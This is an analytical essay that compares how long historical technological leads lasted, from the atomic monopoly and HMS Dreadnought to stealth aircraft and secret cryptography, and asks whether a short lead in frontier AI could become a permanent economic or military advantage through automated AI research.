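| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| American intelligence analysts | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 or later |
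| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Most likely mid-1953 |

President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" build an atomic bomb, according to War on the Rocks. Five days before the Soviet test, the CIA repeated its forecast that the Soviets would have a bomb in 1953.

The CIA relied heavily on estimates of uranium supply to judge Soviet progress toward a bomb. An Anglo-American trust had bought up 97% of the world's known supply, and Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2% uranium, compared with 50% or more in the best ore under American control. But in early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only to make uranium metal, and the shipments were large enough that the Soviets could be producing up to 60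 tons of metal a month. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys more than the shipping figures, and concluded that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore to make that much.

Groves knew more secrets than anyone and made some of the longest forecasts. He knew how hard it had been to build the factories, and he was right that a shortage of uranium and a ruined economy would slow the Soviets down. Gordin thinks his mistake was to leave out Stalin, who could force an entire economy to serve one project. The Soviets also had spies inside the American project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave them at least two years' notice of the plutonium bomb, according to Brow's *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (2017), a US Air Force officer's thesis on three military leads. The Soviets also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when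 they started.

The United States did not learn immediately that its atomic monopoly had ended. An American detection system picked up radiation from the Soviet explosion on 3 September, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *International History of the Atomic Monopoly*.

Historians still dispute what the monopoly achieved in diplomacy. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin. It is hard to name a concession that Stalin made because of the bomb. His officials made a point of belittling the bomb, and one called the monopoly an "illusion". But they wanted to discourage an American attack, so they had reason to say this whether or not they were afraid.

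Some argue that the American atomic monopoly prevented a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Steury reports that the CIA thought such an attack unlikely at the time, and that later research has supported the agency. If Stalin never meant to invade, the bomb had little to deter. But he may have been cautious partly because of the bomb, and his forces did not shoot down the planes that supplied Berlin. The American arsenal was also smaller than most people imagined, with about 50 bombs in mid-1948, none of them assembled. The monopoly probably made the Soviets somewhat more cautious but produced no visible concessions.

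The larger gain came afterwards, because the United States had a four-year start in building warheads and the Soviet Union did not match the American total until the 1970s. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that a free country could not keep the secret of the bomb for long, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In 1946 American officials decided that secrecy alone could not keep them ahead, so they released what was not strictly military for American industry to use. Time's *Science* reported after the Soviet test that radioactive isotopes had become familiar tools in most major laboratories and that making atomic instruments was a thriving industry.

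### HMS Dreadnought

In December 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that could outfight any other afloat. It could fire eight heavy guns to one side, compared with four on ordinary battleships. Its turbine engines drove it at almost 21 knots, while most battleships managed 15 to 18. Germany, Britain's main rival, commissioned its first equivalent, SMS Nassau, on 1 October 1909, so Britain's lead lasted 34 months. By then Britain had seven ships of the new kind, counting the faster and more lightly armoured battlecruisers.

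HMS Dreadnought also made Britain's own fleet obsolete. According to The National Interest's *This One Battleship Changed Naval Warfare Forever*, Britain went from a lead of 25 first-class battleships to a lead of one in the new class. Critics have blamed Admiral John Fisher, who was responsible for the ship, for throwing away a comfortable advantage.

This criticism assumes that the old fleet would otherwise have kept its value. *Dreadnought, HMS* (1914-1918-online, 2016) notes that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning battleships armed only with big guns. Britain could make its own fleet obsolete or wait for another navy to do it. It was probably better off going first, though it would have been better off still if nobody had built such a ship.

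When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17. Most of that lead came from Britain's shipyards and spending over the previous eight years. The head start helped, but Britain would have lost it by 1914 if it had built more slowly than Germany.

Fisher may not have wanted the race that followed. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, argues that he meant the ship to demonstrate new technology and expected submarines and battlecruisers to replace the battleship. The 1905–06 naval budget provided for one battleship and four armoured cruisers. But the navy kept building battleships, so even Fisher could not control how his own side used the innovation.

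### Aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft

Britain also had the first true aircraft carrier, in 1918. The United States and Japan had their own in 1922, so the head start lasted about four years, nearly all of it in peacetime. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* explains that Britain gained little because the Royal Navy, the best in the world at fighting with battleships, first saw carriers as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for its battleships. The Americans and Japanese used carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own, and by 1941 they led the world in carrier warfare.

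The American lead in stealth aircraft lasted much longer. A radar detects a plane by the waves it reflects, and the distance $R$ at which it can do so depends on the plane's radar cross-section $\sigma$, a measure of how strongly it reflects them:

$$R\propto\sigma^{1/4}.$$

In 1974 the Pentagon set out to cut the distance at which radar could detect a plane to a tenth. Detection distance varies with the fourth root of the plane's radar cross-section, so this meant cutting the cross-section to a ten-thousandth. A radar that detects an ordinary plane at 200 km would detect one that met the American target at 20 km. A rival that removed 99% of the reflection would still fall well short, because the same radar would detect its plane at 63 km.

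The F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, entered service in 1983. In the 1991 Gulf War, it flew 2% of the attack sorties and struck nearly 40% of the strategic targets, according to Brow. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, so the United States' lead over China lasted about 34 years.

The American advantage in stealth aircraft ended well before China or Russia had a stealth fleet. Brow dates it from the mid-1980s to 2002, by which time both countries were developing layered air defences to keep American forces at a distance. Those defences could make American stealth less useful. The end date is Brow's judgment, and he considers and rejects an earlier one, March 1999, when Serbia shot down an F-117.

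Stealth planes were hard to build, and this explains better than secrecy why nobody copied them sooner. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, reports that the Soviets learned of the American programme by 1975, within a year of the first studies, by reading the American trade press. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published part of the theory that the American designers used. But the Soviets lacked the ability to build the planes. The coatings that absorbed radar waves changed with temperature and humidity, and shop-floor workers had to learn how to handle them. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Lockheed unit that built the F-117, said of an earlier spy plane that the Soviets could not have copied it even from the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium well enough.

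*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them is now much harder, even with the internet and cyber-espionage. Political scientists had often assumed that a rising country could catch up cheaply by copying the leader's research. Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's attempt to match British battleships before 1914 with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters.

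Their explanation is that a modern imitator needs a far broader industrial base than imperial Germany did, and that much of the know-how is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, they point out that stolen designs can be incomplete or out of date, and that a tiny error in the cooling holes of a jet engine can be catastrophic. Thousands of people hold the missing knowledge, so kidnapping one engineer would not supply it. China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

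Since 2019, China has fitted J-20s with Chinese engines, and in December 2024 it flew two new tailless stealth designs. Gilli and Gilli argued that copying takes a long time however much a government wants it, not that it is impossible. They seem to have been right about how difficult engines are to copy, but the American lead is shrinking.

In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley objects that HMS Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, and that the argument leaves out legal barriers such as export controls. If the first point means Dreadnought was unusually easy to copy for its time, part of the contrast with stealth comes from choosing that ship as the example. The atomic bomb was complex too, yet the Soviets copied it in four years.

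### Secret knowledge about codes

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in a classified 1970 paper that this was possible. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the one now called RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

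Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. The following year, three researchers at MIT found the method that Clifford Cocks had already devised at GCHQ, now known as RSA. GCHQ's lead therefore lasted about six years for the idea and four for RSA. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reported that the agency said nothing in public about its work until 1997 and that Diffie accepted its claim to have been first.

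Britain seems to have gained very little from its head start in encryption. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, GCHQ was reportedly unsure that the method was safe and hesitated to use it. Americans patented the method, built companies on it and, for two decades, received the credit for inventing it.

The American government kept differential cryptanalysis secret for longer. This is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then using the differences in the results to work out the key. IBM researchers discovered it in 1974 while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's cipher for sensitive unclassified data. The NSA asked them to keep it secret, according to an encyclopedia article carried by SolarSPELL, a digital library. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir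 rediscovered and published the method in 1990, 16 years after IBM's discovery.

IBM used its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to make DES stronger. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, a 1994 article by Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, says that because of these safeguards a differential attack would need more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of chosen plaintext. The safeguards protected anyone who used DES, including foreigners. An agency that knew the method could also have attacked foreign ciphers whose designers did not know it, but whether the NSA did so is not public.

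The difference between six years and 16 may be partly luck, but the number of outsiders looking also matters. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that when IBM submitted DES, nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse it. By 1990, cryptography was a large academic field.

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and had it sell many customers machines whose messages American and German codebreakers could read. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA sold its interest in 2018. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters exposed the operation in 2020.

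The advantage lasted almost half a century because the customers, who could have bought better machines at any time, didn't know about it. Some grew suspicious, and Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, but many governments kept buying. The Soviet Union and China were never customers, so the United States learned much about countries such as Iran and Argentina but little directly about its main rivals. Governments stopped using the machines once the operation was exposed, but the agencies kept what they had already learned.

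### Bans on exporting skills, machines and software

Governments have also tried to extend a lead by law. In 1719 Britain made it a crime to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad, and from 1774 it banned the export of textile machinery. Arena Magazine's *Stealing Like a State* describes how Britain itself evaded rivals' bans for about 150 years after its civil war, smuggling in machines and experts, including French silk weavers and German metallurgists.

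Richard Arkwright opened the first successful water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford in 1771. About 12 years later, a German merchant opened a copy near Düsseldorf, also named Cromford. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English mill, sailed to America in 1789 having memorized the design, which customs officers could not detect by searching the ship for machine parts. He had similar machines running in Rhode Island the next year.

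Britain repealed its ban on artisans emigrating in 1824 and its ban on exporting machinery in 1843. In the mid-1800s, it still had more than half of the world's cotton spindles. Its lead in output had outlasted its exclusive technology by more than 60 years, mainly because it had experienced workers, cheap coal, machine makers and overseas markets. The bans may have slowed rivals, but it is hard to say by how much.

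During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee, CoCom. Steury credits CoCom with restrictions on uranium equipment from April 1946, but governments did not set it up until November 1949, so the earlier restrictions must have had another legal basis. The restrictions misled CIA analysts, who assumed in March 1948 that the controls were working and that Soviet atomic plants were short of equipment, which made a late Soviet bomb seem more likely.

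Later controls did not stop every transfer either. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers. By Westwick's account, Soviet shipyards still struggled with quality control, and one loud component can give away a submarine. The Soviet Union also copied IBM's main line of computers, but its first copies appeared in the early 1970s, about seven years after the originals.

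CoCom accounts for at most part of that lag. A 1985 CIA report, quoted by Brow, blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. Of these, the West contributed only to the isolation. CoCom ended in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

American controls on encryption had the least effect on determined users. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and the 128-bit keys that Americans could use have about $3 \times 10^{26}$ times as many. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key from the Netscape browser in eight days with about 120 computers.

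Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it despite US export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. The controls mainly affected people who used the encryption built into their browsers, and spies probably gained something from that. The US government dropped most of the limits in 2000. In 2015, researchers found that many websites, including American ones, still accepted the weak export keys, which attackers could exploit.

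### The leads compared

| Lead | Exclusive window | What ended it | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, United States | 4 years | Soviet test | Larger arsenal until the 1970s |
| Dreadnought, Britain | 2 years 10 months | First German equivalent | Larger fleet in 1914 |
| Aircraft carrier, Britain | About 4 years | American and Japanese carriers | Little, since others used carriers better |
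| Stealth aircraft, United States | About 34 years against China | J-20, though air defences had reduced the advantage by 2002 | Experience in design and production |
| Public-key cryptography, Britain | 4 to 6 years | Independent discovery | Almost nothing |
| Differential cryptanalysis, United States | 16 years | Independent discovery | A stronger public cipher |
| Crypto AG, United States and West Germany | Up to 48 years | Sale of the company, then exposure | Intelligence already collected |
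| Water-powered cotton spinning, Britain | 12 years against Germany, 19 against the United States | Copied machines and emigrant workers | World's largest cotton industry |
| Computers, United States and allies | About 7 years for one IBM line | Soviet copies | A continuing lead in newer machines |
| Strong encryption, United States | Close to none for determined users | Free software | Weak keys in old systems |

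How long a head start lasted is a poor guide to how much lasting advantage it gave. Britain had public-key cryptography to itself for longer than it had the dreadnought, but gained less from it. Countries that kept an advantage after rivals caught up had usually used their head start to build or learn something that a rival's success could not undo, such as warheads, mills or decoded messages.

A short lead can also be enough if it comes at the right moment. In 1940 Germany had radar too, and had been ahead in the underlying science. But Britain had connected its early-warning radar stations to a system for directing fighter planes, and the Germans failed to see how important this was. Brow treats this as a short advantage, but it helped Britain win the Battle of Britain, and a better German understanding of radar in 1941 could not reverse that result.

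### What made some leads last

Secrecy worked best when rivals didn't know there was anything to find. Governments that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG had no reason to look for a flaw. After Hiroshima, everyone knew an atomic bomb was possible, and the Soviet effort became far more urgent. Brow ranks secrecy fairly low among the causes of a lasting lead, because rivals usually respond as soon as they see a technology in use. That fits his three cases, all weapons or defences that the holder eventually had to use in the open, but it fits codebreaking less well, because an agency can read messages for decades without showing anyone how.

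Tacit skill protected stealth technology even after the technology's existence and part of its theory were public. The knowledge was spread across so many people that no single Lockheed engineer could have built an F-117 in Moscow. Tacit skill protected spinning machines less well because one experienced worker, Slater, could carry enough of it across the Atlantic to build a spinning mill with local craftsmen.

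The need to build on an industrial scale slowed the Soviet bomb project, but a government willing to make almost any sacrifice could overcome that obstacle in four years. A strong motive helps most when the obstacle is a shortage of money or labour, which a dictator can redirect, and less when it is a lack of experience, as China found with jet engines. Even a weak motive is enough when copying takes almost no effort, as with PGP.

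How long a head start lasts also depends on the rival's overall strength. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, says the United States had overwhelming military superiority over regional adversaries for more than two decades after the Cold War. China could eventually copy stealth aircraft and build defences against them, but Iraq could do neither.

### The problem with famous cases

These ten leads are not a random sample, because historians write about leads that were dramatic or long, and rarely about one that a rival matched within weeks. This can make the average lead seem much longer than it was. Suppose that 80 out of 100 leads lasted one year and 20 lasted ten, for an average of 2.8 years. If historians write about one in 20 of the short leads and half of the long ones, readers will see four short leads and ten long ones, which average 7.4 years.

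Other biases in the historical record make head starts look shorter. Crypto AG's secret came out only in 2020, and other intelligence advantages that lasted as long may still be hidden. Surprises also attract attention, so the atomic monopoly may be famous partly because it ended sooner than officials expected.

Gilli and Gilli chose China because it should have found copying easy, given its large foreign investment, extensive trade and major espionage effort. They reasoned that if China still struggled, copying must be hard. This is a sensible way to test the claim that copying is easy, but two cases can't show how long an average lead lasts. Brow's three cases are all technologies in which one side gained an advantage, so they can't show how often such investments fail.

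The dates are also a matter of choice. Someone who wants a long stealth lead can count the 34 years from 1983 to 2017, while someone who wants a short one can count the eight years from the plane's first major war in 1991 to its loss over Serbia in 1999. A better study would list all major innovations in a field, including forgotten ones, and fix the rules for dating them in advance.

### Which of these leads frontier AI resembles

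Frontier AI needs industrial scale, as the atomic bomb did. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. For most countries this is as much of a barrier as building a uranium industry was in 1945, but it is less of a barrier for China.

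The materials for AI are also easier to get than those for nuclear weapons. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that the physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have built a nuclear weapon because governments can deny others enriched uranium. Companies sell AI chips around the world, and the ideas spread through papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs. Dotterrer estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by only three months. Most measurements from 2026 show a longer lag, but even eight months would be shorter than every dated window in the table.

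A stolen AI model is far more useful than a stolen blueprint, because the thief can run it without knowing how its developer made it. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies to training the next model, which takes partly tacit skill, so a country that only steals would have to keep stealing. Chinese developers can already train strong models themselves, so tacit skill protects the American lead less than it did in jet engines.

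Distillation, in which a developer learns from a rival model's answers, has no close equivalent among the weapons. A Soviet engineer could not have learned to build an F-117 by watching it fly. In this respect a model on public sale is more like Arkwright's machines, because people who worked with them learned how to build more.

Developers also announce their best models and publish test scores, so rivals quickly learn what is possible and roughly how well it works. But the software flaws a model finds can stay secret until outsiders rediscover them, as differential cryptanalysis did.

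Stealth remained decisive against Iraq long after China had begun to counter it, because weak countries could not do the same. With AI, a weak country doesn't have to train its own model. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, a small government that can rent enough computing power gets the model at the same time as a large one. America's lead over smaller countries may therefore last little longer than its lead over China, as long as Chinese developers keep publishing weights and the smaller countries have people who can use them.

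## Whether a short lead can become permanent

Most past technological leads did little to help the leader stay ahead. Owning HMS Dreadnought didn't make British engineers faster at designing the next battleship. A frontier model may be different because it can work on its own successor, and some writers think this could make a lead of a few months permanent.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, which a country or company has if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). This is a demanding standard, which the United States did not meet even in the four years when it was the only country with atomic bombs, because it still did not dominate the Soviet Union.

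### The argument in four steps

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by people who think the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could reach that position. The argument has four steps.

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research, so a shortage of human experts no longer limits progress.
2. The leader has better AI researchers than anyone else.
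3. They improve the next models faster than rivals can copy them, so a small lead grows.
4. The leader turns this lead into new weapons or far greater production before rivals can respond.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in a rapid "intelligence explosion", where AI keeps speeding up its own improvement, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in an essay on export controls that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

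People who think a short lead can become permanent expect AI to eventually help design missile defences, drone swarms and cyberattacks strong enough to prevent retaliation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors compared the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Only the pitch deck's claim has a date, and it looks wrong so far. Chinese developers have matched the best American models of 2025, and they have matched one from June 2026 in hacking. Aschenbrenner's claim depends on an intelligence explosion that has not happened, so these events don't test it.

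### How faster progress widens the gap

If a follower reaches each level of capability a time $\ell$ after the leader, and the leader's score rises by $v$ points a year, the gap between them is

$$g=v\ell.$$

A follower six months behind trails by 7 points if the Epoch Capabilities Index rises at its long-run pace of 14 points a year, and by 14 points if it rises at 28 points a year. For comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than its older GPT-4o, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

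Progress in early 2026 seems to have been faster than the long-run average of 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by four months and 8 points on average, which implies a pace of 24 points a year. But with Epoch's stricter estimate of the lag, six months, the implied pace is only 16.

The gap formula assumes a fixed lag, but whether the lag stays fixed depends on what the follower does. Suppose the leader's pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year when the follower is 7 points behind.

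| When the follower's pace also doubles | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years | Lag after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 7 points | 7 points | 3 months |
| Six months later | 14 points | 14 points | 6 months |
| Never | 21 points | 35 points | 15 months |

The follower keeps falling further behind only if it never speeds up. In hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Chinese models' lag behind American ones stayed roughly constant in the second half of 2026. If American progress accelerated in that period, Chinese progress must have accelerated too.

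A steady lag may still be dangerous if the leader's progress keeps accelerating. If the leader's pace doubles every six months, its lead over a follower that stays exactly six months behind also doubles every six months, so a gap of 7 points would grow to 56 in a year and a half. The follower would reach the leader's present level in six months, but by then it might be too late to matter.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

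The best evidence for the first step comes from inside Anthropic, and outsiders can see little of it. The company gave METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, unusual access to its research. Anthropic then redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did this to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The precaution is reasonable, and it suggests that Anthropic thinks rivals could use its methods if they knew them.

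Tom Davidson, who studies this question at the research organisation Forethought, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that progress at Anthropic has become roughly twice as fast, and that METR guesses AI caused most of the increase. Anthropic had earlier said that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a piece summarised in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

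AI also seems to be getting good at deciding what research to do. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, with the same coding agent carrying them out. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

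If the doubling continued, a rival four to six months behind would get a quarter to two-fifths as much from each experiment as the leader. That would be a large handicap, but the ratio would stay the same as long as the lag did. A rival in a country that Anthropic serves could buy the same model, so the second step holds only for models that the leader keeps to itself or for rivals it refuses to serve.

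The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Responding to METR's report, nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from training its models to reason, about a year later.

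Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this explanation. It found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had accelerated, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. If reasoning models explain all of it, the increase is a single step that other developers can copy. Anthropic trailed OpenAI in 2024, and its later increase let it overtake OpenAI.

### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

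In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the effective number of equally likely options the model chooses between fell by about 2% a year before February and 14% a year afterwards.

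The data show that something changed at OpenAI, but not that AI research systems caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may therefore have been working through a backlog, in which case the pace would slow once it finished. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely right, but it requires no new cause, and data from one company over less than a year can't rule it out.

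Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, and that much of the 22-point difference in their capability came from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't measure this stage. So loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that capability is rising seven times as fast. Anthropic's own version of the capability index recently rose by 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), about twice Epoch's long-run average.

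### Whether the gains feed on themselves

The third step requires each improvement to make the next one easier, so a single increase in speed isn't enough. Davidson breaks this loop into three links: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

The middle link is the most doubtful, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory had ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might be waiting for experiments to finish. Davidson notes that Anthropic's progress doubled although the growth in its training compute did not speed up. This is evidence against the view that extra researchers barely help without more chips, but it doesn't test his preferred view that computing power would limit progress only at several times today's pace.

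A leader's progress might also slow because some discoveries work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a large one 4 times as efficient. A leader that stopped adding chips would stop getting the extra benefit of larger runs. Davidson thinks this has little effect on the overall case for a software intelligence explosion, given how companies probably measure their progress, but he says they would need to publish more data to settle the question. After METR's report, he thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

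### An economic model of lasting dominance

Sytsma, an economist at RAND, asks when a lead in AI would make one economy permanently richer than another. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening through economic feedback until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. Such an advantage may not give military control, and his model leaves out armies and alliances.

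The model has a leader and a follower. The gap in the quality of their technology, $\Delta x$, changes at the rate

$$\dot{\Delta x}=\phi+\lambda_x\Delta x+\beta\Delta z.$$

Here $\phi$ is a temporary head start, $\Delta z$ is the gap in how widely each economy uses AI, and $\beta$ is how much developers learn from that use. The most important term is $\lambda_x$. If it is negative, copying shrinks the technology gap, but if it is positive, the gap is self-reinforcing, as in an intelligence explosion. In two more equations, better technology can increase use, a hardware shortage can limit it, and the richer economy can invest more in hardware.

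Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that each country can deploy it reliably, and that nobody loses control of it. He drew the other values at random from wide ranges, ran the model 4,000 times and counted how often the leader became 100 times as rich within 20 years.

| Head start | If investment adjusts quickly | If investment adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
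| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities for the real world. He drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which means he assumed a self-reinforcing technology gap in about five-eighths of the runs. The hundredfold gap appeared in 1,942 of those roughly 2,500 runs, but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so.

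The upper limit of 0.5 is also partly a guess. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software improves at a rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms, which means it doubles every six months, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of it stays exclusive to the leader after copying:

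$$0.25\times0.5\times(4-1)\times1.4\approx0.53.$$

If only a tenth stayed exclusive, the limit would be about 0.2. The model's inputs therefore include much of what the third step is meant to prove.

The model's results are more useful for comparing causes. Making the head start eight times as long raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap by 16 to 20 percentage points, while changing the sign of $\lambda_x$ moved that share from about 5% to 78%. About a fifth of the runs converged whether the head start lasted three months or two years. The model's head start is also broader than early access, because it gives the leader an advantage in technology, use and hardware, whereas a bank or agency that received Mythos early got no extra chips.

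In the model, a country could also become dominant without an intelligence explosion. In 80 of the 82 exceptional runs, the leader earned more from AI, spent the money on hardware, used AI more widely as a result and learned from that use. Sytsma's short account, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 14.5 years for this slower route, compared with about ten for an intelligence explosion. China could follow this route too, since it is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale.

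### How quickly rivals copy the gains

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that governments are giving up safety rules for an AI advantage that disappears within months. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A percentage gap is a poor measure of how many months one country is ahead, but the lags measured in months support his main point about AI so far. Proponents of the third step can reply that humans did most of the research during this period.

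Much of what developers learn becomes public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public data sets and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Chinese developers could use these improvements as soon as anyone else. But the experiments used at most a ten-millionth of the computation in a run with $10^{26}$ operations, and they can't show how much the leading companies have kept secret.

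Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train and that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this makes powerful AI hard to contain, because a rival needs less hardware than people thought. At $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second per chip, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, about 32,000 chips could perform $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days. Several Chinese companies can probably assemble that many. A reply in the thread points out that Kaplan said only "most", so the strongest models, such as Mythos, could have used more.

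The low figure covers only the final training of a model and leaves out the failed experiments from which the developer learned how to train it, so it understates what a rival would need to develop such a model on its own. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in it. A follower that obtained the finished method could probably repeat it with modest hardware, but one that had to discover the method would need far more. The leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on keeping its methods secret, and leaks and espionage may not speed up as research does.

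### Turning research into military power

To become permanent, a short lead in AI research would have to turn into a lead in something that forces rivals to make concessions. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the ordinary rate, and a country might be able to find the submarines that carry its rival's nuclear missiles.

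The gap formula gives an idea of how fast research would have to move for a short lead to be decisive. At ten times the normal pace of military science, a four-month lead would be worth 40 months of ordinary progress, slightly more than Britain's 34-month lead with HMS Dreadnought, which didn't let it dominate Germany. At 100 times the normal pace, four months would be worth 33 years, about as long as the American lead over China in stealth aircraft, which were overwhelming against Iraq in 1991.

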